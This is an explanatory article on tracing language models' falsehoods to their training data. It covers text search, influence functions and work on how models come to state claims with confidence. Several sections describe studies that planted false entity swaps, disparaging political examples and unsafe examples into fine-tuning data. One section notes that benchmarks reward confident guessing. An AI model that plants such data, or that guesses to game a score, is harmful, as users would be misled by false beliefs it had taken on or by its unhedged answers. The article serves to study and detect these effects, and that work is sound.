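Some falsehoods come from text the model wrote during post-training rather than from the pretraining corpus. A model may write a false sentence in its reasoning and still reach the right final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models memorised such sentences strongly enough to choose them later over abstaining. A developer who kept the post-training records could look for the source there, but a search of web pages would miss it.

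Asking the model the same question in different words can screen out many guesses before anyone searches the training data. An answer that stays the same could still come from a true statement that the model misapplied, as in the car-wash error.

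## Can text search find the source of a false statement?

Popular myths and copied errors may well have a source in the training data, but a developer would have to find that source among billions of documents. The approach that takes the least compute is to search the corpus for text that resembles the model's answer. A search can look for the same wording, count shared words or compare overall meaning, and each method misses different pages.

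### Matching exact wording

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its full training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, runs the system for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the system searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including the post-training data.

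Reading all that text for every answer would take far too long, so the developers sort it in advance into a suffix array. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end, and the array lists every suffix in order, like the entries in a dictionary. All the places where a phrase occurs are then next to each other in the list. A search checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase and repeats. This takes about 40 steps even for trillions of tokens.

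The same search also finds the longest match. Suppose the corpus contains "the bridge fell and the bridge rose", and the model writes "the bridge fell in 1911". The model's phrase isn't in the list, but the search ends where it would be, between "the bridge fell and..." and "the bridge rose". One of these two neighbours must contain the longest match, which here is "the bridge fell". OLMoTrace repeats this search from every position in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

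Many matches are stock phrases. To find the distinctive ones, the system multiplies the frequencies of each match's tokens and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens, which comes to 23 matches for an answer of average length in the tests. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing ten at random if there are more, and ranks them with a keyword formula called BM25. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

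These shortcuts keep the display readable, but they make falsehoods harder to remove. The false part of an answer may be too short or too ordinary to be shown, and ten random documents are a small sample of those that repeat a widespread myth.

Liu and colleagues evaluated the results on 98 conversations, with GPT-4o rating each document's relevance from 0 to 3. The top document scored 1.82 on average, and the top five scored 1.50. In an earlier round, GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with those of a human expert. The scale measures how closely a document fits the topic, so a document can score well without stating the claim. The evaluation did not measure how often the system finds the source of a falsehood.

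The paper's fact-checking example uses a true statement, that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The user clicks the highlighted words, reads the matching page and can usually follow a link to the original website to judge whether it is reliable.

In Ai2's example of a hallucination, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data. According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, Ai2 traced the error to post-training data and used the finding to improve the 32-billion-parameter model. Jiacheng Liu, the paper's first author, also told VentureBeat in *What's inside the LLM* that the tool had exposed bad post-training data. This case suited exact matching because a cutoff date has fairly standard wording and the post-training data has only 1.7 million documents.

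HKUST Library also suggests that a passage without a match may be a hallucination. But a true sentence may also lack a match if its wording is new, and the false cutoff date had a match.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. Ai2 was less careful in its press release on Business Wire, where it promised that users could "verify the sources behind key model outputs". InfoQ (2025) reported that Ai2 has since brought the tool to its Olmo 3 models, which come with a corpus of 9.3 trillion tokens.

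### When the wording changes

Exact matching fails when a source uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but every new name broke up a match. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it therefore scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked.

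*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) can find matches even when words have been added, removed or replaced with similar ones. It does this by combining a suffix array with lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each word. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finished within 0.28 seconds. An exact search for "olympics gold medalist" finds 838 matches, while SoftMatcha 2 also finds the 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist".

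The method also returns "olympics silver medalist", which is a different claim. This matters when the falsehood is a wrong name or date, since a page with the correct one may look like a close match. The method compares one word at a time, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", or a sentence with a completely rewritten version of it.

BM25 ignores word order. It scores a document d by adding up a contribution from each word w in the query:

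score(d) = sum over w of IDF(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average document length. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain. The constant k controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula penalises long documents.

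If the query is the invented falsehood "A convicted forger designed the Tarrow Bridge", BM25 gives "Tarrow" and "forger" a lot of weight and "the" almost none. A page that says the engineer behind the crossing at Tarrow had served time for faking banknotes makes the same claim, but "Tarrow" is the only distinctive word it shares with the query. A page about the bridge's tolls, with "Tarrow Bridge" in every paragraph, could easily rank higher.

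Embedding search is better at finding paraphrases. Like the early systems for matching claims to fact-checks, it represents the meaning of each whole text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares these lists. The developer calculates the documents' embeddings in advance, which keeps searches fast. The page about the banknotes should now rank well. But one embedding has to summarise a whole passage, and it captures the subject better than the details. If a long history of the bridge mentions the forger in one sentence, that sentence may barely affect the embedding.

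### Pages that repeat a claim to deny it

A fact-check of the Tarrow claim would probably repeat the claim, as the Snopes page on Facebook's fees does. BM25 would score the page higher for the repeated words, and an embedding search would correctly match it to the claim by subject. Both methods could therefore rank the fact-check above pages that present the falsehood as true.

There are many such pages for popular falsehoods. Fact-checkers use a shared format called ClaimReview to record the claims they check. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analysed 214,646 of these claims. Fact-checkers had rated about 164,000 of them (76%) false or misleading, and each of those has a published fact-check that a training corpus might include.

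*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search methods account for negation. Each test pairs two documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked, with two queries, one for each document. A method passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing passes 25% of the time.

| Type of search | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
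|---|---|
| Keyword search (TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25) | 2% |
| Embedding search, most models | 7–23% |
| Embedding search, best model | 39% |
| Cross-encoders, which read query and document together | 25–65% |
| The language model o3-mini, ranking the documents | 77% |

Keyword search does worse than chance because the two documents have almost the same words. It tends to put the same document first for both queries, which gets one of them wrong. Most embedding models have a similar problem. Models that read the query and document together do better but are too slow to run on a whole corpus, so developers use them to re-rank a shortlist. Language models newer than o3-mini may well beat its score.

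Training on examples of negation raised the scores, but for most types of model the gains did not carry over to a second dataset, where the negation was in the queries rather than the documents.

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about keyword search. They used a language model to rewrite sentences in real documents so that each made the opposite claim, then compared how search methods scored the original and edited versions. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25, a keyword search method, scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two recent embedding models did so in only 58% and 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

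BM25's score changes when an edit adds or removes one of the query's words, whatever that does to the meaning, so this result doesn't show that BM25 understands negation. A fact-check that quotes a claim in full contains all of its words, so BM25 may rank it as high as a page that asserts the claim. The test is also imperfect. Two human annotators checked a sample of the edited documents, and one judged that 88% no longer supported the original claim, while the other judged that 58% didn't.

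The weakness affects specialist subjects too. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, found that systems using only embeddings retrieved text on the right topic but missed evidence that contradicted a claim. A developer looking for the source of a false statement wants to exclude contradicting text rather than find it, but both tasks require telling contradiction from support.

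### A test with known sources

Real corpora rarely come with a record of which page supports which answer. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in *DataDignity* by training nine models on invented articles. They removed near-duplicates and articles whose topics seemed to be real, which left 3,537. Each article has five short questions that the models did not see in training.

The researchers made the search harder by adding other versions of each article. Some paraphrase it and others place its facts inside an article on an unrelated subject, and both kinds count as correct sources. The researchers also added decoys, which keep the topic and most of the wording but leave out or change the facts that answer the questions. A method that looks only for similar text should therefore wrongly select the decoys.

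The researchers also asked the models each question in five ways. They then gave each search method the model's answer and, for some methods, the original question. The table shows Recall@10, the percentage of answers for which at least one correct source appeared in the top ten results, averaged over the nine models.

| How the researchers asked | Best of eleven standard methods | Activation method | Trained scorer |
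|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly, or in several steps | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The trained scorer is a small neural network that learned from answers with known sources. Training moved each answer's list of numbers closer to those of its sources and further from those of decoys and other similar articles. The researchers trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on answers from the rest. In 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question style, it beat whichever standard method did best for that combination.

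The activation method, SteerFuse, needs no training. It compares a representation of the answer with the model's internal state as the model processes a document, then combines the result with an embedding search. The embedding search accounted for about 96% of the benefit of combining the two, so the internal state added little except when the researchers had swapped words.

An average of 52.2 means that an auditor who reads the top ten documents for each of 100 answers would find at least one real source for about 52 answers, compared with about 37 for the best standard method. Like Success@10, the measure doesn't show how many other sources the auditor would miss. Li and colleagues leave calibrated confidence scores to future work, so the auditor would have to read the lists to find out which 48 or so contain no real source.

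The scorer's success also depends on how the question is worded, which the average doesn't show. For Qwen3-8B, one of the nine models, it put a real source first for about 60% of direct questions but only 12% of indirect ones. Users often ask about a subject indirectly, so the lower figure matters in practice.

Searching a real corpus would be harder because there would be billions of candidate documents instead of thousands, and many false answers would have no source. The developer would also need answers with known sources to train the scorer. The test's decoys omit or change the claim, whereas a fact-check repeats it in order to deny it, so the test doesn't show whether the scorer would avoid fact-checks. The eleven standard methods did not include BM25, and the only one based on shared wording, MinHash, found almost nothing.

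### One falsehood, 61 pages

Suppose a corpus contains 61 pages that mention the forger and the Tarrow Bridge. One states the claim in exactly the model's words, and 50 state it in other words. The other ten debunk it, and six of those quote the model's exact sentence. The results below are estimates for this invented case, assuming the two top-ten searches return none of the corpus's other pages about the bridge.

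| Search | Pages that assert the claim (of 51) | Debunkings (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 6 |
| BM25, top ten | 1 to 4 | 6 to 9 |
| Embedding search, top ten | about 8 | about 2 |
| Embedding search, top 200, then a language model reads each page | most | few |

Exact matching finds the seven pages that contain the sentence. BM25 should also return these seven in its top ten, then fill the last three places with the other pages that share the most words with the claim. If the embedding search doesn't distinguish assertions from denials, its top ten will contain the two in roughly the same proportions as the 61 pages do.

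Deleting everything the exact search found would remove six corrections and only one of the 51 false pages. The embedding search gives a much better list, with eight false pages, but deleting those would still leave 43.

The approach in the last row is the most promising for removal, because the embedding search only has to get the relevant pages into a shortlist of 200. It would still miss any false page ranked lower, such as a long history of the bridge with one sentence about the forger.

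### Whether the model learned it there

If a search of the complete training data finds a page that asserts the claim, the claim was available to the model, which rules out fabrication. But an exact search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model fabricated the claim, because the data may state it in different words.

As with the invented package names, though, a match doesn't show that the page caused the error. There are only a few natural ways to say that a forger designed a bridge, so the model could have learned the story from the 50 paraphrases and happened to use the same sentence as the remaining page.

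In tests by Chang and colleagues, BM25 was better than their influence method at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding those that change a model's predictions. To find out whether the model learned about the forger from the 51 pages, a developer would have to estimate their influence or retrain the model without them.

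## Can influence estimates find the documents that caused a false belief?

Influence estimates use the finished model to predict how it would change if developers retrained it without certain documents, such as the 51 pages about the Tarrow Bridge forger. According to *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), a report on how researchers use such methods, one benefit would be linking wrong answers to the training examples most responsible for them, assuming the methods can be made efficient and reasonably accurate for large models.

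### From retraining to a formula

The most widely studied estimates come from influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. Influence functions start from the leave-one-out question of how removing a single document from the training data would change the model.

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would change with a small increase in each parameter, the numbers that training adjusts. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the gradient changes as the parameters move, so it describes the curvature of the loss. The derivation, which Sindlinger and colleagues set out in full, then takes five steps:

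1. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over n documents. At that minimum, the documents' gradients add up to zero.
2. Changing the weight of document d by a small amount ε upsets this balance by ε × g(d), where g(d) is the gradient of the loss on d.
3. The parameters shift until the balance returns. A shift s changes the average gradient by H × s, so H × s + ε × g(d) = 0. The shift is therefore s = −ε × H⁻¹g(d), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. It makes the shift larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat.
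4. Each document has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing d means setting ε to −1/n. The shift is then (1/n) × H⁻¹g(d).
5. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on the answer, g(a), gives the change in that loss.

The result is

influence of d on a ≈ (1/n) × g(a) · H⁻¹g(d)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A positive value means removing the document would make the answer less likely, so the document supported the answer.

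A model with one parameter, θ, is small enough to check by hand. Its training data are the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 5, and it predicts θ for all of them. Its loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², so the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 2. There the gradient for the 5 is 2 − 5 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 5 will change θ by ¼ × (−3) = −0.75. The actual change is −1, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 1.

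The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the quarter that comes from the 5. Dividing −0.75 by the remaining 0.75 gives the correct −1. With a million numbers instead of four, the error would be about one part in a million.

The influence score is the estimated change in the loss on the answer of interest. If that answer is 5, its gradient is also −3, so the score is −3 × −0.75 = 2.25. A positive score means the 5 supported the answer. If the answer is 1, the gradient is +1 and the score is −0.75, because the 5 had moved the prediction away from 1.

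### Why the estimate weakens in large networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradients cancel out and the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large networks rarely reach one, because developers usually stop training before the loss settles. If the gradients don't cancel out, the third step no longer gives the shift that retraining would produce.

The curvature can also make the estimate unreliable. A network's loss is flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, and curves downwards in others, which can reverse the sign of the estimate. Damping, a common remedy, adds a small constant to the curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues, citing a 2022 analysis by Bae and colleagues, warn that the standard remedies move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

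*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem, called saturation. Once a model predicts a fact almost perfectly, its loss on that fact is close to zero, and so is the gradient. The documents that taught the fact may then get uninformative scores. Saturation could make confident falsehoods especially hard to trace, since the falsehoods a model gives the highest probability would leave the weakest signal. Some methods reduce the problem by adding up gradient products from several checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

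### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, and ranking a corpus would require a gradient with 8 billion entries for every document. Researchers therefore compress each gradient by random projection, multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter list that roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. Chang and colleagues kept 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages. The index took up 87 terabytes, but they could reuse it for every question.

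The methods differ mainly in how they handle curvature:

- **Gradient similarity** ignores it. The method treats the loss as equally curved in all directions and compares the direction of the document's gradient with that of the answer's.
- **TrackStar**, the method of Chang and colleagues, estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. It gives less weight to about 1,000 directions that the questions share, such as those that reflect a stock phrase like "is located in the following country". It also scales all gradients to the same length, so that long passages don't dominate.
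- **K-FAC** approximates the curvature of each layer of the network separately. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the full table would have about 1.1 trillion entries. K-FAC builds an approximation from two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, with about 2 million entries in total. This works only to the extent that the two vary independently.

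Better curvature estimates still take more computation. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) timed several methods on 5,473 training examples. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, gradient similarity took half an hour of processor time, while EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, took five hours. They could not scale EK-FAC to a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that move the model

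Akyürek and colleagues built the first quantitative benchmark for tracing facts to training examples. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, on Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. They then tested the methods on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, so the fine-tuning sentences were the likely source. For each fact, the methods ranked the true sources alongside about 300 other sentences, including the top 100 from BM25, the keyword formula.

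The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a true source always comes first and 50 if the highest-ranked one always comes second. BM25 scored 78 without using the model. The best gradient method scored 62, and a method that compares the model's internal representations of sentences scored 64.

The order reversed on invented facts, where the gradient method scored 100 and BM25 scored 88. The researchers had given each entity several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that questions shared fewer words with their sources. The facts were also new to the model, which removed the saturation problem.

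Testing a method on a small pool of candidates can make it look better than it is. In tests by Chang and colleagues, TRAK, an earlier gradient method, scored 40 on the same scale with 300 distractors per fact, but 0.1 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences in their collection.

The main experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole pretraining corpus, a version of C4 with 160 billion tokens. The researchers traced 5,415 facts and measured the results in two ways. A second model judged whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. They also gave the finished model one more training step on each passage and recorded how much the fact's probability rose.

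| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the fact's probability after one more step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Embedding search | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The passages TrackStar found had about 2.5 times as much effect on the model as those BM25 found. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar chose raised the probability of the fact by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences labelled as stating the fact.

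However, the extra-step test favours gradient methods. A training step moves the parameters along a passage's gradient, so a passage whose gradient resembles the answer's will tend to raise the answer's probability almost by construction. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage again, whereas the effect of removing it depends on what the model learned from it the first time. More training on a passage the model has fully learned might add little, even if the model needed that passage to learn the answer.

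Some of the passages TrackStar ranked highest show that text can influence a model's answer without stating it. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about another person's native language, the top passage gave Amsterdam as a birthplace, from which the model could have inferred Dutch. A few results were noise, such as a podcast advertisement retrieved for a question about where Cadillac began.

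As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top results more often stated the fact, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of passage. Larger models may therefore be easier to trace than the small ones used in most of these experiments, although the gap was still wide at 8 billion parameters.

### A test with planted falsehoods

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on short factual statements, some of which they had falsified. They chose 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada, and replaced the first with the second in half of the relevant examples. In one altered example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. A model trained on this data might answer that Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, died in Canada. The cheese example helped cause this error but shares almost no words with the question about Ferrero.

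This design removes most of the advantage that BM25 gets from shared wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 placed 31% of the responsible examples in its top 50, while gradient similarity placed 63%. On an adapted version of the 2022 benchmark, where sources and questions share many words, BM25 found 87% and gradient similarity found 26%. But a simple comparison of the model's internal representations also found 63% of the planted sources, so the improvement did not require gradients.

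Jiao and colleagues then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the models. They tested the retrained models on questions to which the original models had given the planted answer in all five attempts. The table shows how often the retrained models still gave the planted answer.

| Method used to choose the deletions | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
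| BM25 | 18% | 22% | 27% |
| Comparison of internal representations | 13% | 28% | 20% |
| Gradient similarity | 13% | 10% | 1% |

For the largest model, deleting the examples with the most similar gradients almost eliminated the planted answers. This is the best evidence here that influence estimates can find the causes of a falsehood, but it comes from a few thousand short examples, and the researchers planted the falsehoods themselves.

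The table has no row for random deletions, so it doesn't show how far the rates would have fallen through retraining alone. The first model happened to be consistently wrong on these questions, and a second model might do better on some by chance. The measure also counts only the planted answer, so a switch to a different false answer would look like a success.

### What the top-ranked sentences contain

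Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence estimates find the right text when models learn from ordinary prose. They trained GPT-2-style models with up to 356 million parameters on either 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text from Common Corpus or 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained a second model without the sentences that carried the relevant facts or grammatical patterns.

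The facts came from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three differently worded sentences. Many facts barely appeared in the training text, so the researchers focused on those whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

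For each supported fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. This removed 0.6% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2% of those in Wikipedia.

Accuracy on the supported facts fell by only 3.7 points for Common Corpus, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points for Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. These are net figures, and the changes in each direction were larger. The full Wikipedia model got 659 facts right. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong, but it also got 158 right that the full model had got wrong. Some of these gains came from the multiple-choice format. For instance, with "Warsaw" gone from the training data, it no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

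The 398 surviving facts suggest that deleting the sentences that state a falsehood may not remove it from a model. The filters may have missed some names for an entity, and the model may have guessed from general patterns or related facts. Each model had only one training run, so chance probably accounts for some of the losses and gains.

The researchers then used the influence methods to trace the facts that the filtered models had lost, 52 for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. For each fact, the methods ranked the removed sentences together with 5 million others. Each sentence's score was its influence on the right answer minus its influence on a wrong one, which should cancel effects common to both.

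For the Common Corpus model, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities, and for the Wikipedia model, at most 26% did. A closer look at K-FAC's results on Wikipedia found that 66% of the top ten sentences named only one entity. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, such a sentence might mention Paris but not France.

These sentences may still have helped the model. Mentions of a single entity are far more common than mentions of both, and they can make the right answer more likely in general. But the scoring method also contributed to their high scores. About 22% of the top sentences had no verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name more weight in such a short text.

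Grammar was often easier to trace. One test used the contrast between "There are few cars", which is grammatical, and "There are all cars", which is not. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained this construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best influence method reached only 30%, while BM25 reached 100% by matching the pronoun. On facts, BM25 did worse than the best influence method, but ranking by differences put it at a disadvantage. The right and wrong versions of a statement differ only in the answer, so BM25 gave high scores to any sentence that mentioned the right answer. It did much better when it ranked sentences using the right version alone.

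The models in this study are tiny by current standards, but results on larger ones are similar. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

### Scores that change from run to run

A developer who deletes documents must then train a new model. A document that mattered in one training run may not matter in the next, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) showed this in *f-INE* with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They swapped the order of two images and left the rest of the data unchanged. One image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

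An average over several runs can also mislead. Suppose that deleting one document always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. Both deletions have the same average effect, but a developer who retrains only once will probably see no improvement from the second.

f-INE uses a statistical test to estimate influence. At many points during a single training run, it measures how closely the gradients of a random batch of examples match the gradient for a test question, with and without the suspect example in the batch. The easier it is to tell the two sets of measurements apart, the higher the example's influence score.

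The researchers tested f-INE on a language model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset with 50 added examples that subtly disparaged Joe Biden. They did the same with examples about abortion. f-INE ranked more than 60% of the Biden examples in the top fifth of the data, compared with 44% for LESS, an existing gradient method. Its scores also varied 64% less over three training runs. Despite this improvement, deleting the top fifth would still leave up to 40% of the planted examples and remove many harmless ones. The planted examples also taught an attitude, which may leave different traces from a false date or name.

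### Falsehoods that nobody planted

Most of this evidence concerns true facts or material that researchers planted.

| Study | What the researchers traced | Was it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Wikipedia facts and facts about invented entities | No, or invented |
| Chang and colleagues | 5,415 facts, and the model's own wrong answers to 1,592 of the questions | Mostly no |
| Jiao and colleagues | Swapped entities in fine-tuning data | Yes, planted |
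| Sindlinger and colleagues | Facts about pairs of entities, and grammar | No |
| Panda and colleagues | Biased answers in fine-tuning data | Opinions, planted |

The wrong answers in the study by Chang and colleagues are the nearest thing to a test on naturally acquired falsehoods. For each one, the researchers used TrackStar to find passages that had influenced the model's answer. They found supporting passages for 28.5% of the answers, but many of these answers were not really wrong. For example, the model said Ricky Gervais works as an actor, while the answer key listed comedian.

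Only 7.1% of the top-ranked passages supported the model's answer. A much larger share matched part of the question or the answer, which suggests that the model was often guessing from incomplete information. When the model classified the French word "Présent" as English, one of the top-ranked passages was a page with repeated statements that an entry was available only in English and other languages. The page contains no false claim about the word, so a developer would have nothing to correct.

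Chang and colleagues did not retrain the model without these passages or count how many were false. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) concerns errors in fine-tuned models, where the set of possible sources is much smaller than a pretraining corpus. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) concerns the confidence models express rather than the falsehoods themselves. No published study appears to have used influence to trace false beliefs that a model acquired from ordinary pretraining text and then checked the results by retraining.

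The results for true facts should carry over to some falsehoods, because a gradient doesn't depend on whether a text is true. A myth asserted on thousands of pages should be about as traceable as a fact asserted on as many. The scores of pages that contradict the myth are harder to predict. In principle, a page that gives the correct answer should get a negative score for the false answer, so a developer would know to keep it. But a fact-check that quotes the myth also trains the model to predict the myth's words, so it could get a positive score.

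In a related experiment, Jiao and colleagues used influence methods to find unsafe examples in fine-tuning data, then added safe examples that looked similar, such as refusals of harmful requests. The accuracy of LESS, one of the influence methods, fell from 0.63 to 0.37 on Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it misidentified many of the refusals as unsafe. The accuracy of a classifier that judged the content of each example fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. A developer could similarly use a classifier to remove fact-checks from a list of influential pages.

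A direct test on natural falsehoods could follow the design of Sindlinger and colleagues, with myths in place of true facts. Finding suitable falsehoods would be harder than getting enough computing time, since their whole study took about 1,730 hours of processor time. A model has to assert a falsehood consistently before anyone can trace it, and their best model gave consistently correct answers for only 13.4% of the facts in the full benchmark. Models of that size may therefore hold few stable beliefs of any kind.

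## Why do models state falsehoods with confidence?

The pages about the Tarrow Bridge forger could explain why a model names a forger as the bridge's designer. They are a weaker explanation for why it does so without hedging, since a model could learn the same story and write "possibly a convicted forger". If the model learns the claim and the certainty from different training text, deleting the source of the claim may not remove the certainty.

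### Separating the claim from the tone

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed how sure three open models sounded without retraining them. They had another model score how much doubt each answer expressed. They averaged a model's internal state over the questions it answered with the most doubt, and subtracted the average for those it answered with the least. Adding this difference to the internal state while the model was writing made its answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A difference computed from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets, so it seems to control how the model speaks in general rather than what it knows about any subject.

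The confidence a model expresses is only loosely related to its actual uncertainty. The researchers estimated actual uncertainty by sampling several answers to each question and checking how much their meaning varied. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between this measure and expressed doubt was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on the third.

When the researchers adjusted the tone to match the uncertainty, Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% of all answers, averaged over the three sets. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. The model still had whatever false claims it had learned, but it asserted fewer of them.

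### Tracing stated confidence to training text

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* presents TracVC, a method for tracing a model's stated confidence to its training text. The researchers asked a model a question, then asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer was correct. They used BM25 to retrieve ten training examples about the content, which shared words with the question and answer, and ten about expressing confidence, which shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They searched the pretraining and post-training data separately.

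TracVC scores each example by gradient similarity to the whole exchange, including the stated probability. It then compares every content example with every confidence example, making 100 comparisons for each question and body of training data. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of comparisons in which the content example scores higher, divided by the number in which the confidence example does.

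A ratio above 1 means that text about the subject usually had more estimated influence than text about expressing confidence, which could be unrelated to the question. A ratio below 1 means the opposite. The researchers tested 11 open models from the OLMo and Llama families, counting versions saved at different stages of post-training. The 4,817 questions came from five sets, including TruthfulQA. The table shows the ratios for the three finished OLMo models.

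| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Comparisons won by content examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

The researchers suggest that OLMo2-13B may have learned to imitate the language of certainty without learning when certainty is justified. They think larger models may be more sensitive to such surface patterns, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size. Later stages of post-training raised the ratio for some models and lowered it for others, but it generally stayed on the same side of 1.

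The ratios are weak evidence about causes. Twenty examples are a tiny sample of the training data, and BM25 misses paraphrases. Scores for single examples are noisy, so the researchers combined many comparisons. Even then, the result depends on how they summarized the scores. For OLMo2-13B, the content examples had the higher average score but lost most of the comparisons.

Leaving the stated probability out of the calculation barely changed the ratios, which were 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also raises doubt about what the scores measure. The scores may reflect which training data resembles the rest of the exchange, rather than which data led the model to state that probability. Retraining without the confidence examples would be a better test, but the researchers did not do this. They also traced confidence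 in all answers, not only the false ones.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

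The same researchers' theorem shows that pretraining already leads models to guess at rare facts. If developers then try to raise scores on these tests, they have little reason to use post-training to replace the guesses with abstentions.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then

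expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

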